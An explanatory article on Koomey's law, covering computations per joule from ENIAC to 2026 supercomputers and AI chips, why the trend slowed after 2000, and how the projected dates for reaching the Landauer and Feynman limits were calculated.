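# Koomey's law: how computations per joule have grown, and when the trend would meet the Landauer limit

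## Koomey's historical survey and his revision for the years after 2000

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations a computer performs per unit of electricity has grown exponentially since the 1940s. It is named after Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who worked at Stanford University and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) used a regression to estimate that this number had doubled every 1.57 years for more than six decades. Koomey later analyzed the years after 2000 separately and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years. Like Moore's law, the older observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, Koomey's law is an empirical trend, and no principle of physics guarantees that it will continue.

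Koomey measures efficiency in computations per kilowatt-hour, while most later work uses operations per joule. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. If the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by g each year, efficiency doubles every ln 2 / g years. Koomey's fitted slope of 0.440 per year therefore corresponds to a doubling time of 1.57 years.

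The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Erasure has this minimum because it merges two possible states into one. The bit might have held 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 either way. The underlying physical laws never merge two distinct states, so the lost distinction has to end up in the surroundings, as entropy and therefore as heat. The minimum doesn't apply to a step whose inputs can be worked out from its outputs, because such a step merges nothing. Ordinary processors merge states all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible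 pairs of inputs.

### What the survey measured

Koomey first planned to extend an earlier study of servers to computers in general. In *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Koomey (2010) said he changed his plan when he came across the work of the economist William Nordhaus, who had compiled the performance and cost of computers back to the age of hand calculation. Koomey kept the performance figures but replaced cost with electricity use. For each machine, he divided the computations per hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it consumed in that hour.

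For example, ENIAC, the 1946 American computer with which the survey begins, performed 18.2 computations a second, or about 65,500 an hour. It drew 150 kilowatts, so it performed 437 computations per kilowatt-hour. This figure is its peak-output efficiency. A different measure, typical-use efficiency, also accounts for the long hours that most computers spend idle.

Computations are harder to measure than joules. ENIAC could add about 5,000 numbers a second, so its 18.2 "computations" are units of an index rather than additions. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used addition time for the oldest devices, which did little besides add. For computers from around the Second World War until about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND that combines word length, memory, calculation time and the time spent on input and output. For modern machines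 he used benchmark suites such as SPEC, whose programs include a chess player, a compiler and a simulated car crash. He then linked these measures into one series. An ideal index would weight every task by its price, but Nordhaus acknowledged that almost no data exist on what computers spent their time doing or what that work was worth.

The size of the unit doesn't affect the doubling time, because multiplying every machine's score by the same number leaves the slope unchanged. But if the newer benchmarks gave machines higher scores than Knight's formula would have, part of the measured growth would be an artefact of linking the two measures. It is hard to see what could serve as an independent check across a span that runs from artillery tables to web browsers. The unit also matters a great deal for any comparison with the Landauer limit, which is defined per bit erased, because the index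 doesn't give the number of bits a machine erases per computation.

*Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009), the manuscript that the team sent to the journal, gives the fullest account of the data. It lists 76 machines, 36 of which the team added to Nordhaus's collection. They rated each added machine by dividing its score on a published measure by the score of a reference computer that Nordhaus had already rated, then multiplying the result by that computer's rating. They mostly had to use a theoretical rating computed from the processor's specifications, because only half a dozen of the machines had SPEC results. Where both existed, the theoretical method gave results between 8% lower and 20% higher than SPEC, a negligible difference over sixty years of growth.

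They accepted only measured power for the denominator, because the figure printed on a computer's power supply typically overstates its real consumption by a factor of two or three. The early measurements come from surveys that Martin Weik published for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in 1955, 1961 and 1964. Koomey metered old machines himself, including a Commodore 64 and an Apple IIe in Microsoft's computer archives and others in his in-laws' basement. Getting a modern desktop to full load sometimes meant opening fifteen browser windows in quick succession. He subtracted 5 watts for the screen from the measurement for each of the two laptops, to make them comparable with desktops. The team added 20 watts for a few machines from around 2001 that had only an idle measurement. For three computers with powerful graphics cards, they included the card's electricity use but not its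 computations.

### Results by era

The list runs from ENIAC's 437 computations per kilowatt-hour to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for a 2008 MacBook, a gain of nearly four trillion-fold. In his 2010 talk, Koomey gave doubling times of 1.6 years for all computers, 1.5 for PCs and 1.35 for vacuum-tube machines. He fitted straight lines to the logarithm of efficiency and reported an R², the share of the variation the line explains, of 0.983 for all computers from 1946 to 2009 and 0.970 for PCs from 1975 to 2009. The regressions in the 2009 manuscript, which start the PC era in 1981, break the record down further. The ranges below are the manuscript's 95% intervals for each slope, converted into years.

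| Machines and period | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% range (years) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1946–2009 | 76 | 1.57 | 1.53–1.62 | 0.983 |
| Vacuum tubes, 1946–1958 | 10 | 1.35 | 0.94–2.40 | 0.778 |
| Shift to transistors, 1958–1963 | 19 | 1.18 | 0.59–463 | 0.208 |
| Discrete transistors, 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 | 1.13–2.48 | 0.960 |
| PCs, 1981–2009 | 31 | 1.49 | 1.39–1.61 | 0.963 |

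The long-run growth rate is well determined, but the differences between eras are not. The abstract in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* (Koomey, 2011) describes growth as faster than average with tubes and slower with discrete transistors, which were packaged separately before integrated circuits. But the doubling time for the discrete-transistor era is 1.55 years, almost the same as the overall average, and it is based on only five machines, three of which (the PDP-11/20, the Cray-1 and the IBM PC) already used integrated circuits. The data are compatible with one steady rate, plus a jump when transistors replaced tubes.

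The R² of 0.983 also needs careful interpretation, because almost any steady rise produces a high R² when a quantity grows a trillion-fold. Individual machines in the full sample typically lie a factor of 3.4 above or below the line. A decade of slower growth at the end would barely lower the R², and the sample contains such a decade.

Tubes and transistors improved at similar rates, which Koomey and colleagues explain by noting that for both, the changes that made machines faster also saved power. Smaller tubes had less capacitance to charge and needed lower currents, and less heat meant fewer failures. Smaller transistors switch faster and move fewer electrons. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) reported the finding as "Koomey's law", and Koomey told the magazine that the trend applied to any information technology that switches with electrons, not just chips.

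Gene Frantz of Texas Instruments had earlier seen the same pattern in digital signal processors, the specialised chips that handle sound and radio signals in devices such as mobile phones. Frantz (2000), in *Digital Signal Processor Trends*, stated that the power these chips use per million instructions per second halves every 18 months, and called this Gene's law. The figures in his table fall a little more slowly, from 250 milliwatts in 1980 to 0.1 in 2000, which is a halving about every 1.8 years.

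### The slower rate after 2000

Koomey and colleagues expected the trend to hold for at least another five to ten years, partly because of the theoretical headroom that the physicist Richard Feynman had estimated in 1985, but it had probably already slowed when they made this prediction. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"*, put the doubling time of peak-output efficiency after 2000 at 2.7 years, summarising an article he had written for IEEE Spectrum with Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD. Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, gave 2.6 years and explained that the 2011 article had not examined the years after 2000 in detail, and that he found the slowdown when he re-analysed its data.

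The 2011 article reported only the faster rate. Accounts of Koomey's law often misdate the 2.6-year figure to that year, an easy mistake because the figure is based on the article's data.

The difference between the two rates compounds over time. In ten years, a doubling time of 1.57 years produces 6.4 doublings, a factor of about 83, while a doubling time of 2.6 years produces 3.8 doublings, a factor of about 14. Koomey and Naffziger give these factors as 100 and 16 in their 2016 article in Electronic Design because they rounded the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years. Over two decades, the unrounded rates produce factors of about 6,800 and about 200.

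### How falling voltage produced the gains, and why it stopped

Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues set out, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, how a transistor's dimensions, voltages and materials should change together as it shrinks.

A chip computes by charging and discharging small capacitances, and each switch uses energy proportional to CV², the capacitance times the square of the supply voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor S, the capacitance falls by S. If they also lower the voltage by S, V² falls by S² and the energy per switch falls by S³, as tabulated in a University of Notre Dame lecture on chip design. Each chip generation shrank dimensions by a factor of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area, cut the energy per switch by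 a factor of about 2.8, and let transistors switch 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as fast with 1/2.8 of the energy per switch, draw the same power per unit of area, so chips became denser and faster without running hotter. Two of the three factors of S in the energy saving came from lowering the voltage.

The trouble is that transistors never turn off completely. A transistor conducts when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and if the supply voltage falls but the threshold doesn't, the transistor becomes slow, so engineers had to lower both. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, a tenfold increase takes a drop of at least 60 millivolts. That rate depends on temperature and doesn't improve as the transistor gets smaller. Frantz compared such a transistor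 to a tap kept on the verge of opening, which will drip. One drip is negligible, but a chip has millions of them. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this leak becomes significant once the layer is less than seven atoms thick.

In 2000 Frantz gave 1.5 volts as the operating voltage of advanced signal processors and reported road maps that expected 0.2 volts within a decade. That drop alone would have cut the energy per switch by a factor of 56. In practice, chipmakers struggled to bring supply voltages below about 1 volt. They turned to other measures, such as putting several processor cores on one chip, but Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, says that these could not restore the historical rate.

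The size of the slowdown roughly fits this explanation. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* estimates that switching events per unit of energy used to increase by a factor of 2.8 per generation and more recently by a factor of 2, with a generation lasting two or three years. The earlier rate corresponds to a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.0 years, and the recent one to between two and three years. Koomey's doubling times of 1.57 and 2.6 years fall inside those ranges. The agreement is only limited evidence, because Koomey measured whole computers, including their disks and power supplies, while the college's figures are for transistors.

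The dates fit this explanation less well. Koomey puts the end of Dennard scaling at "2000 or so". Others commonly put it at about 2005, and The Shape of Code gives 2007, the year it also gives for the end of rising clock speeds. The dates differ partly because people count different events. Voltage reductions tailed off over several years, and clock speeds stopped rising only afterwards. Voltage had also fallen more slowly than the ideal rule for many generations before that, so Dennard scaling never held exactly and had no sharp end. Still, if the later dates are right, the end of Dennard scaling cannot by itself explain a slowdown that began in 2000.

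### How firm the break is

The 2009 table allows a check on Koomey's figure. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of the efficiencies of its 30 machines from 2000 to 2009 gives a doubling time of 2.6 years, with a 95% range of about 2.1 to 3.3. (The range is calculated from the table and is not one of Koomey's published results.) The old doubling time of 1.57 years is well outside this range, so the slowdown is unlikely to be just scatter if these machines are a fair sample of their time. They may not be, because they were largely the ones whose power use somebody had measured.

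The figure itself is much less certain. If the fit starts in 1999, which adds a single Dell desktop, the doubling time drops to 2.3 years; if it starts in 1997, which also adds one Sun server, it drops to 2.1. Leaving out the two laptops, both from the last two years of the sample, raises it to 2.8. The team also rated the added machines from 1999 to 2004 against one Dell workstation and those from 2005 to 2009 against another. As a result, a 2004 desktop with a 3.0-gigahertz Pentium 4 is rated at 9,632 million computations per second, while a 2005 machine with a 3.4-gigahertz Pentium 4 is rated at 4,906 million. An error of that size, almost a whole doubling, is negligible in a sixty-year trend but large in a trend covering one decade.

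The evidence for the year of the break is weaker still. Koomey assumed the date by fitting a separate line from 2000 onwards. The table could hardly have established it, because it contains only two machines from 1994 to 1999. The listed efficiencies barely double between 1993 and 1999, and then the one machine of 2000 is eleven times as efficient as the one of 1999. This pattern reflects the small number of machines, not a real stagnation in the 1990s followed by a leap in a single year. Nordhaus had the same difficulty dating a far more dramatic break, the take-off of computing power in the 1940s. He found that 1944 was the most likely year but could not confidently distinguish it from the years on either side.

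The best support for the slower rate comes from outside the original sample. Koomey found that data AMD supplied on its own processors from 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on his post-2000 trend line, though his co-author, Naffziger, worked at AMD. Using results from SPECpower, an industry benchmark for servers, the two also found that peak-output efficiency doubled every 2.9 years between 2009 and 2016.

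## Later measurements of supercomputers, AI chips and everyday computers

Koomey's slower rate, a doubling about every 2.6 years, is based on a few dozen desktops, laptops and servers and on one chipmaker's data. Researchers have since measured supercomputers and AI chips too. At full load and fixed precision (the number of bits that represent each number), most find doubling times between 1.9 and 2.9 years, so the slowdown isn't limited to Koomey's sample. Some published doubling times are much shorter, down to about one year. Most of these figures count operations on numbers with fewer bits, or include the time a computer spends idle.

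### Supercomputers

The TOP500 is a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Operators submit their results on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A companion list, the Green500, ranks the machines by Linpack speed divided by power draw, or floating-point operations (FLOP) per joule. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, caution that submission is voluntary and that almost nobody checks the results independently.

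In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey describes a 2019 study of these lists that he did with Zachary Schmidt and Samuel Naffziger. They counted each supercomputer only the first time it was listed, because machines stay on the list for several editions and counting them each time would record old technology under a new date. Using data from 2009, when the power figures start to become reliable, to 2019, they found that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years. The rate was the same for the fastest machine, the fastest tenth and the whole list, although the larger groups scatter more widely around the trend line.

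Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Their sample was 9,682 computers from thirty TOP500 lists, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024), but they must have counted many machines more than once. Thirty lists have 15,000 places, and Benhari and colleagues calculate that a system stays listed for 1.4 years on average, or about three editions, so the lists held roughly 5,000 different machines.

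Repeat listings probably don't explain the gap between 2.1 and 2.29 years, though. Old machines that stay listed lower the average efficiency, but the maximum depends only on the best machine in each list. The longer period doesn't obviously explain it either, since Benhari and colleagues found that efficiency grew faster than before for a few years after 2019. The choice of machine does differ, as Koomey's study ranked computers by speed, while Prieto's rate follows the most efficient ones. The gap is also small, at 39% growth a year against 35%.

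According to Benhari and colleagues, the best efficiency on the Green500 rose from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, doubling about every 2.5 years. Growth then almost stopped, with the German machine JEDI leading at 72.7 billion in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) and KAIROS in Toulouse leading at 73.28 billion in June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). At Prieto's rate, the 2023 record would have more than doubled by June 2026, but it rose by 12%.

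JEDI and KAIROS both use Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip, so the efficiency record has stalled for lack of better hardware. Few new machines that could bring it are arriving. The November 2026 list had only 27 newcomers, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). KAIROS is also a small machine, 445th in speed on the June list, and small systems have a slight efficiency advantage over large ones with the same technology. El Capitan in California, the second-fastest computer in the world, manages 60.94 billion FLOP per joule.

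These figures are for whole machines, and chips have higher rated efficiency. The fastest computer of 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, uses a new processor called the LX2. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, gives the processor's specification as 60.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second at 690 watts, or 87 billion FLOP per joule. LineShine as a whole achieves 52 billion. Its roughly 45,000 processors would draw 31 megawatts at their rated power, but the whole machine draws 42, and it reaches only 80% of the processors' theoretical speed on Linpack. Any comparison of chip and supercomputer trends has to allow for both losses, although they affect the doubling time only if they change from year to year.

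### AI chips and the effect of precision

Most studies of AI chips rely on manufacturers' specifications. Epoch AI, a research group, has collected these for more than 180 accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years for operations on 16-bit numbers. At that precision, Nvidia's H100 is rated at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. Supercomputers built on the H100 reach about 68 billion, about a twentieth as much, in the Green500, which measures operations on 64-bit numbers and includes the whole machine's energy use.

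The rate is a little slower for complete AI systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up, between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers added up the advertised 16-bit speed of each system's chips and divided the total by the system's power requirement, which they often had to estimate. Performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year, doubling every 2.4 years, and nearly all of the gain came from better chips. Three generations of Nvidia chips dominated these systems, whereas Epoch AI's chip trend follows the most efficient designs, including Meta's in-house MTIA. This difference in chips may be enough to explain the slower rate.

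In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the trend in energy per operation to find when regenerating an AI-made image becomes cheaper than storing it. For each data-centre chip in Epoch AI's collection, they divided the rated power by the rated speed, once at 16 bits and once at the lowest precision the chip supports. Comparing the two results makes it possible to separate the effect of precision. Energy per operation fell by 31% a year at 16 bits and by 42% a year at the lowest precision, so computations per joule doubled every 1.9 and 1.3 years respectively.

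Shorter numbers save energy because the chip moves fewer bits and needs smaller circuits to multiply them. Over eight years, the two rates compound to a 19-fold gain at 16 bits and a 78-fold gain at the lowest precision. The second gain is about four times larger because the lowest precision fell from 16 bits on Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to 4 bits on its B200 of 2024, and each halving of the number length roughly doubles the operations a chip can do for the same power. Shortening the numbers therefore accounts for two of the about 6.3 doublings in the faster series. This source of growth will run out soon, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

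The 16-bit series also includes a one-off gain. Zheng and colleagues give 14.14 joules per trillion operations for the P100, 1.28 for the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 for the B200. Efficiency therefore doubled every 1.2 years between the first two chips and every 2.6 years between the last two. Between the P100 and the A100, Nvidia introduced circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, the operation that dominates AI work. Three chips are too few to establish a break in the trend, but they suggest that the 1.9-year doubling time averages a rapid gain from the new circuits with slower growth afterwards.

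The gain from lower precision is real, but only for calculations that tolerate rough intermediate steps. The TOP500 organisers run a second benchmark, HPL-MxP, in which a computer may do much of its arithmetic at low precision as long as the final answer is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. El Capitan runs it 9.6 times as fast as ordinary Linpack, so a user who needs the equations solved gets an equally accurate answer sooner. A FLOP-per-joule figure that mixes precisions doesn't show whether a particular calculation can benefit in this way.

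Results from the same benchmark may help explain why the Green500 record has stalled. Japan's Fugaku, from 2020, gains a factor of 4.5 from mixed precision, while a SoftBank system with B200 chips gains a factor of 24.4, the most in TOP500's ranking. If chipmakers now put most of their effort into numbers shorter than 64 bits, efficiency at 64 bits can stall while AI chips keep improving. LineShine is an exception because it is new but gains only a factor of 3.6.

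### Computers that are mostly idle

Most computers, unlike supercomputers and AI systems, are not bought to be kept busy. In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger estimated from a battery-life benchmark that a typical computer runs at its peak 1–2% of the time. They argued that peak-output efficiency therefore describes ordinary use poorly, and that engineers had shifted their focus to average power, partly to make batteries last longer.

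Their alternative, typical-use efficiency, is ideally the number of computations a machine performs in a year divided by the electricity it uses in that year, including in idle, standby and sleep. There is no accepted profile of what computers do all year, so they instead divided an index of maximum speed by an index of average power consumption. The result shows the trend in efficiency but not its absolute level, and it assumes that people use faster computers just as intensively as slower ones. If people do the same work on a machine twice as fast and leave it idle for longer, the index overstates the gain in useful computation.

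This measure could improve quickly because it depends mostly on idle power, which designers could cut in many ways without better transistors. For example, they could switch off unused processor cores and disks, and wake them fast enough that nobody notices. Suppose a laptop draws 30 watts at full load for 2% of the time and 5 watts otherwise, an average of 5.5 watts. Halving the full-load power lowers the average only to 5.2 watts, but halving the idle power lowers it to about 3 watts.

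Koomey and Naffziger found that the typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebooks doubled every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. They could compare efficiency at full and low load directly for servers, because the SPECpower benchmark records power at several load levels. For 2009–2016, they found that servers' peak speed divided by power at full load doubled every 2.9 years, while peak speed divided by power at 10% load, which is typical of company servers, doubled every 1.7 years. Both measures use the same peak speeds, so the whole difference comes from power at low load, which must have fallen about 3.3-fold relative to power at full load.

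This ratio can't keep falling. If the imaginary laptop's idle power drops to a quarter of a watt, the brief periods at full load use 71% of its energy, and further progress depends on peak-output efficiency again. Koomey and Naffziger expected laptops to reach this point within about a decade. Until then, they expected reductions in idle power to keep raising typical-use efficiency, which they projected would double every 1.5 years over 2008–2020.

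For servers, the gain from lower idle power seems to have ended early, and for a different reason. Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues (2024), in *16 Years of SPEC Power*, analysed 676 benchmark results for servers with Intel or AMD processors. On average, idle servers drew 70.1% as much power as fully loaded ones in 2006. This share fell to 15.7% in 2017, still well above zero, but was back up to 25.7% by 2024. It rose for servers with Intel processors and fell slightly for those with AMD processors. Tröpgen and colleagues suspect that processors with more cores also run more background tasks, which keep interrupting their sleep, but they looked for correlations and found nothing conclusive. Efficiency under load rose throughout.

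### AMD's efficiency goals

The fastest rates come from AMD's reports on its own targets. For its notebook processors, the company announced a 31.7-fold gain in typical-use efficiency from 2014 to 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* reports a 38-fold gain from 2020 to 2025, a doubling every 0.95 years, for nodes of one processor and four accelerators used to build AI systems and supercomputers. For whole racks of AI equipment, AMD estimates a fourfold gain from 2024 to 2026, or one doubling a year, and aims for a 20-fold gain by 2030.

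The node figure combines two kinds of work: 64-bit matrix arithmetic for science, and arithmetic at 16 bits or similar for training AI. AMD weights them by the electricity it expects each market to use, which gives AI 87% of the total. The power figures are the components' rated values, adjusted for idle time and cooling. Nearly two of the 5.2 doublings came in the first year, when AMD replaced the MI50, a graphics chip without dedicated matrix circuits, with the MI100, which has them. Much of the gain therefore depends on the choice of starting point.

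AMD's efficiency gains are much smaller on Linpack, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, than on the company's own index. The index doubled, from 6.8 to 13.5, between AMD's MI250 node and its MI300A node. On Linpack, Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee that uses a version of the MI250, achieves 55 billion FLOP per joule, and El Capitan, which uses the MI300A, achieves 61 billion, only 11% more. The Italian energy company Eni owns one machine of each kind, and the newer one is 16% more efficient. The difference between the two measures is consistent with the weight AMD's index gives to AI, but a laboratory that needs 64-bit arithmetic would have seen very little of the doubling.

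The rack figure covers more equipment and relies more on estimates. It includes processors, memory, networking, storage, and the fans and pumps inside the rack, and performance is a weighted mix of calculating speed, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth. It also assumes that customers shift to shorter numbers. AMD puts the share of 16-bit operations at 93% in training and 66% in running models in 2024, falling to 65% and 15% in 2026. If halving the length of a number doubles the speed, this shift alone would raise average calculating speed about 1.2-fold in training and 1.7-fold in running models.

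AMD's measured index was 1.7 in 2025, below the 1.9 that its goal required. The index rose to 4.0 with the MI455X, AMD's accelerator for 2026, but that value combines measurements with modelled data because AMD did not yet have complete results for the chip in August 2026. AMD expects the final measurements to be within 5% of its estimate.

Koomey was a paid consultant on this work. AMD commissioned him to analyse the historical data and refine the method for the rack goal, and says he validated that method. It also worked with his firm, Koomey Analytics, on the energy assumptions behind the node goal. Koomey's website lists AMD as a client, and Naffziger, his co-author on several of the efficiency studies, speaks for the company on its targets. Koomey's involvement is a reason to think the method is competent, but it isn't an independent audit of the results. AMD's own chief technologist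 approved the modelled data for 2026.

### Which differences are real

| Source | Machines and period | Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey | Supercomputers, first listings, 2009–2019 | Linpack, 64-bit | 2.1 |
| Prieto and colleagues | Supercomputers, 9,682 entries, 2008–2023 | Linpack, 64-bit, maximum | 2.29 |
| Epoch AI | Leading AI chips, up to 2024 | Specifications, 16-bit | about 2 |
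| Pilz and colleagues | 57 leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Specifications and estimated power, 16-bit | 2.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre AI chips, 2016–2024 | Specifications, 16-bit | 1.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same chips | Specifications, lowest precision | 1.3 |
| Electronic Design | Servers, 2009–2016 | SPECpower, full load | 2.9 |
| Electronic Design | The same servers | SPECpower, typical use | 1.7 |
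| Electronic Design | AMD notebooks, 2008–2016 | Typical use | 1.7 |
| AMD | AMD notebook chips, 2014–2020 | Typical use | 1.2 |
| AMD | AMD nodes, 2020–2025 | Rated power, mostly AI work | 0.95 |
| AMD | AMD racks, 2024–2026 | Partly modelled, falling precision | 1.0 |

Two pairs of rows describe the same hardware in the same years, so the differences within each pair come only from how efficiency is defined. Using lower precision shortens the doubling time of AI chips from 1.9 to 1.3 years, and using low-load power shortens that of servers from 2.9 to 1.7 years. Differences this large can make a trend appear to have returned to the old doubling time of 1.57 years. None of the studies that hold precision fixed and measure at full load finds a rate that fast.

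The gap between the doubling times for servers (2.9 years) and supercomputers (2.1 years) is harder to attribute to definitions, because both rates come from benchmark runs at full load in overlapping years. Here the machines themselves developed differently, as the servers in SPECpower rely on general-purpose processors, while supercomputers increasingly added accelerators, which do more arithmetic per joule. By June 2026, 276 of the 500 fastest supercomputers had them. Moving work to accelerators raises efficiency, but an operator can do this only once, and afterwards efficiency grows only as fast as the accelerators improve.

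The evidence is least settled for the years since 2023. The record efficiency for 64-bit calculations has barely risen, while AMD's estimates for AI racks show efficiency doubling every year. Some of the difference is due to numerical precision. Linpack and 16-bit results for 2026 accelerators would show how much of the rest comes from better hardware.

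## Calculating when the trend would reach the Landauer limit

The date when Koomey's law would reach the Landauer limit depends on how fast efficiency grows and how far it is from the limit. The distance is harder to determine because it requires converting operations into erased bits, and an operation may erase anything from a few bits to many thousands. The calculation behind the best-known date, 2048, skips this conversion.

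### The origin of 2048

Older versions of Wikipedia's article on Koomey's law gave 2048 as the year the trend would reach the Landauer limit. The calculation used a blog's estimate that computers in 2011 had 0.00001% of the efficiency the limit allows, which leaves room for a gain of 10⁷, or 23.3 doublings. At Koomey's original doubling time of 1.57 years, those doublings would take 36.5 years. At his later figure of 2.6 years, they would take 60.5 years, which moves the date to about 2071.

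There is no sign that Koomey ever published 2048, or any other date, for reaching the Landauer limit, though people often credit the 2048 date to him. fxSolver's reference page *Landauer's Principle* states that efficiency gains must stop by about 2050 "according to Koomey's law", which readers can easily take to mean that Koomey gave the date. The 2048 date has also spread without the calculation behind it. Permacomputing, a website about computing with few resources, gives 2048 alongside a doubling time of two years, but the same calculation with that doubling time would give 2058.

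The 0.00001% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It corresponds to 3.5 × 10¹³ erasures per joule. The 2008 MacBook in Koomey's survey performed 1.7 × 10¹⁵ computations per kilowatt-hour, or 4.7 × 10⁸ per joule. Even allowing for three more years of growth, the two figures agree only if each computation erases 20,000 bits or more. That may be roughly right for a whole computer, but the calculation includes no justification for it. If each computation erases only one bit, the MacBook was at about 10⁻¹² of the limit, and efficiency growing at Koomey's original rate would reach the limit in 2070.

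### Koomey's projection and Feynman's estimate

Koomey, Matthews and Williams (2013) calculated in *Smart Everything* that if the long-term trend continued, computers would reach "Feynman's limit", which is different from the Landauer limit, in 2041. Koomey had given the same year in a 2012 conference talk, as reported in GfxSpeak's *Koomey's Law rewrites the future of computing*.

The limit comes from Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that the energy used per computation could fall by a factor of 10¹¹. Koomey put the gain between 1985 and 2009 at about 40,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 2.5 million, or 21.3 doublings. At 1.57 years per doubling, the trend would reach the limit in 2042. Rounding the doubling time to 1.5 years gives the published date of 2041, and the slower doubling time of 2.6 years gives 2064. Koomey and colleagues derived the 40,000 figure from the regressions in the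 2011 article, and doubling every 1.57 years for 24 years produces the same factor, so it is not an independent measurement of progress.

In *The Computing Machines in the Future*, a lecture given in Tokyo, Feynman (1985) considered how small a computer's parts could be. He supposed that a single atom could hold a bit, for example in the direction of its spin, and that three interacting atoms could form a logic gate. Such a gate would take up about 10¹¹ times less space than a transistor of the time, and he estimated that switching it would take about 10¹¹ times less energy.

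Feynman's limit is below the Landauer limit. He put the energy of one switch in a 1985 transistor at 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ kT. Dividing that by his factor of 10¹¹ gives 0.01 to 0.1 kT, while erasing a bit dissipates at least 0.69 kT, the Landauer limit. Feynman could go lower because his three-atom gates were reversible, meaning that they erase no information. They also lose less energy the more slowly they run, so the factor of 10¹¹ isn't a fixed limit.

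For ordinary machines, which do erase bits, Feynman gave a much smaller figure of 80 kT per switch. He argued that this is enough for reliable operation because the chance of heat flipping a switch back is then e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. (The printed lecture has 10⁻⁴³, which appears to be a slip.) A billion transistors, each switching ten billion times a second for thirty years, switch 10²⁸ times, so even one error would be very unlikely. Going from 10⁹ or 10¹⁰ kT to 80 kT is a gain of between 10⁷ and 10⁸. If efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years from 1985, computers would have made that gain between 2022 and 2027.

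The 2041 date therefore extends a trend in ordinary computers to a limit that only reversible computers could reach. Feynman expected engineers to keep using irreversible gates "for a very long time and perhaps forever". The projection also applies an estimate for a single switch to whole computers. This is valid only if the number of switches per computation stays the same, and if wires, memory and power supplies improve as fast as the transistors.

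Koomey didn't regard Feynman's limit as final. According to the journalist David Ferris, he pointed out at the 2012 conference that researchers had just made a transistor from a single atom, though the 2013 review notes that it worked only at the temperature of liquid helium. In 2011 he had told MIT Technology Review that progress was "only limited by our cleverness, not the physics". Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, took this remark to mean that Koomey disagreed with applying the Landauer limit to his law. Zhang reads too much into the remark, because Koomey was talking about the room for improvement that Feynman's estimate left, and the article doesn't mention Landauer.

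### The dates 2050 and 2080

Several other authors give 2050. In the Cambridge lecture notes *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation*, Greaves estimates that the chips of 2016–2018 used about a million times the Landauer limit. A factor of a million is 20 doublings, which take 30 years at 18 months each, and Greaves rounds the result to 2050. At 2.6 years per doubling, the date would be around 2070.

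*Low-level Theory* (2018), an online article, also gives a date of 2050. It estimates that the most efficient supercomputer of the time, which performed 17 billion FLOP per joule, was at roughly 0.0001% of the limit. This is correct only if each floating-point operation erases about 21,000 bits, and the article's only support for converting bits to operations is that an operation "takes some bits to compute".

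Zhang accepts that the original version of Koomey's law would reach the Landauer limit in 2050, but expects the trend to reach it later because growth is slowing. Zhang proposes that the annual growth rate falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. Under this formula, growth slowed by only about a quarter between 1970 and 2020. Koomey's doubling time lengthened from 1.57 to 2.6 years, a 40% slowdown, so Zhang's curve may still be too optimistic.

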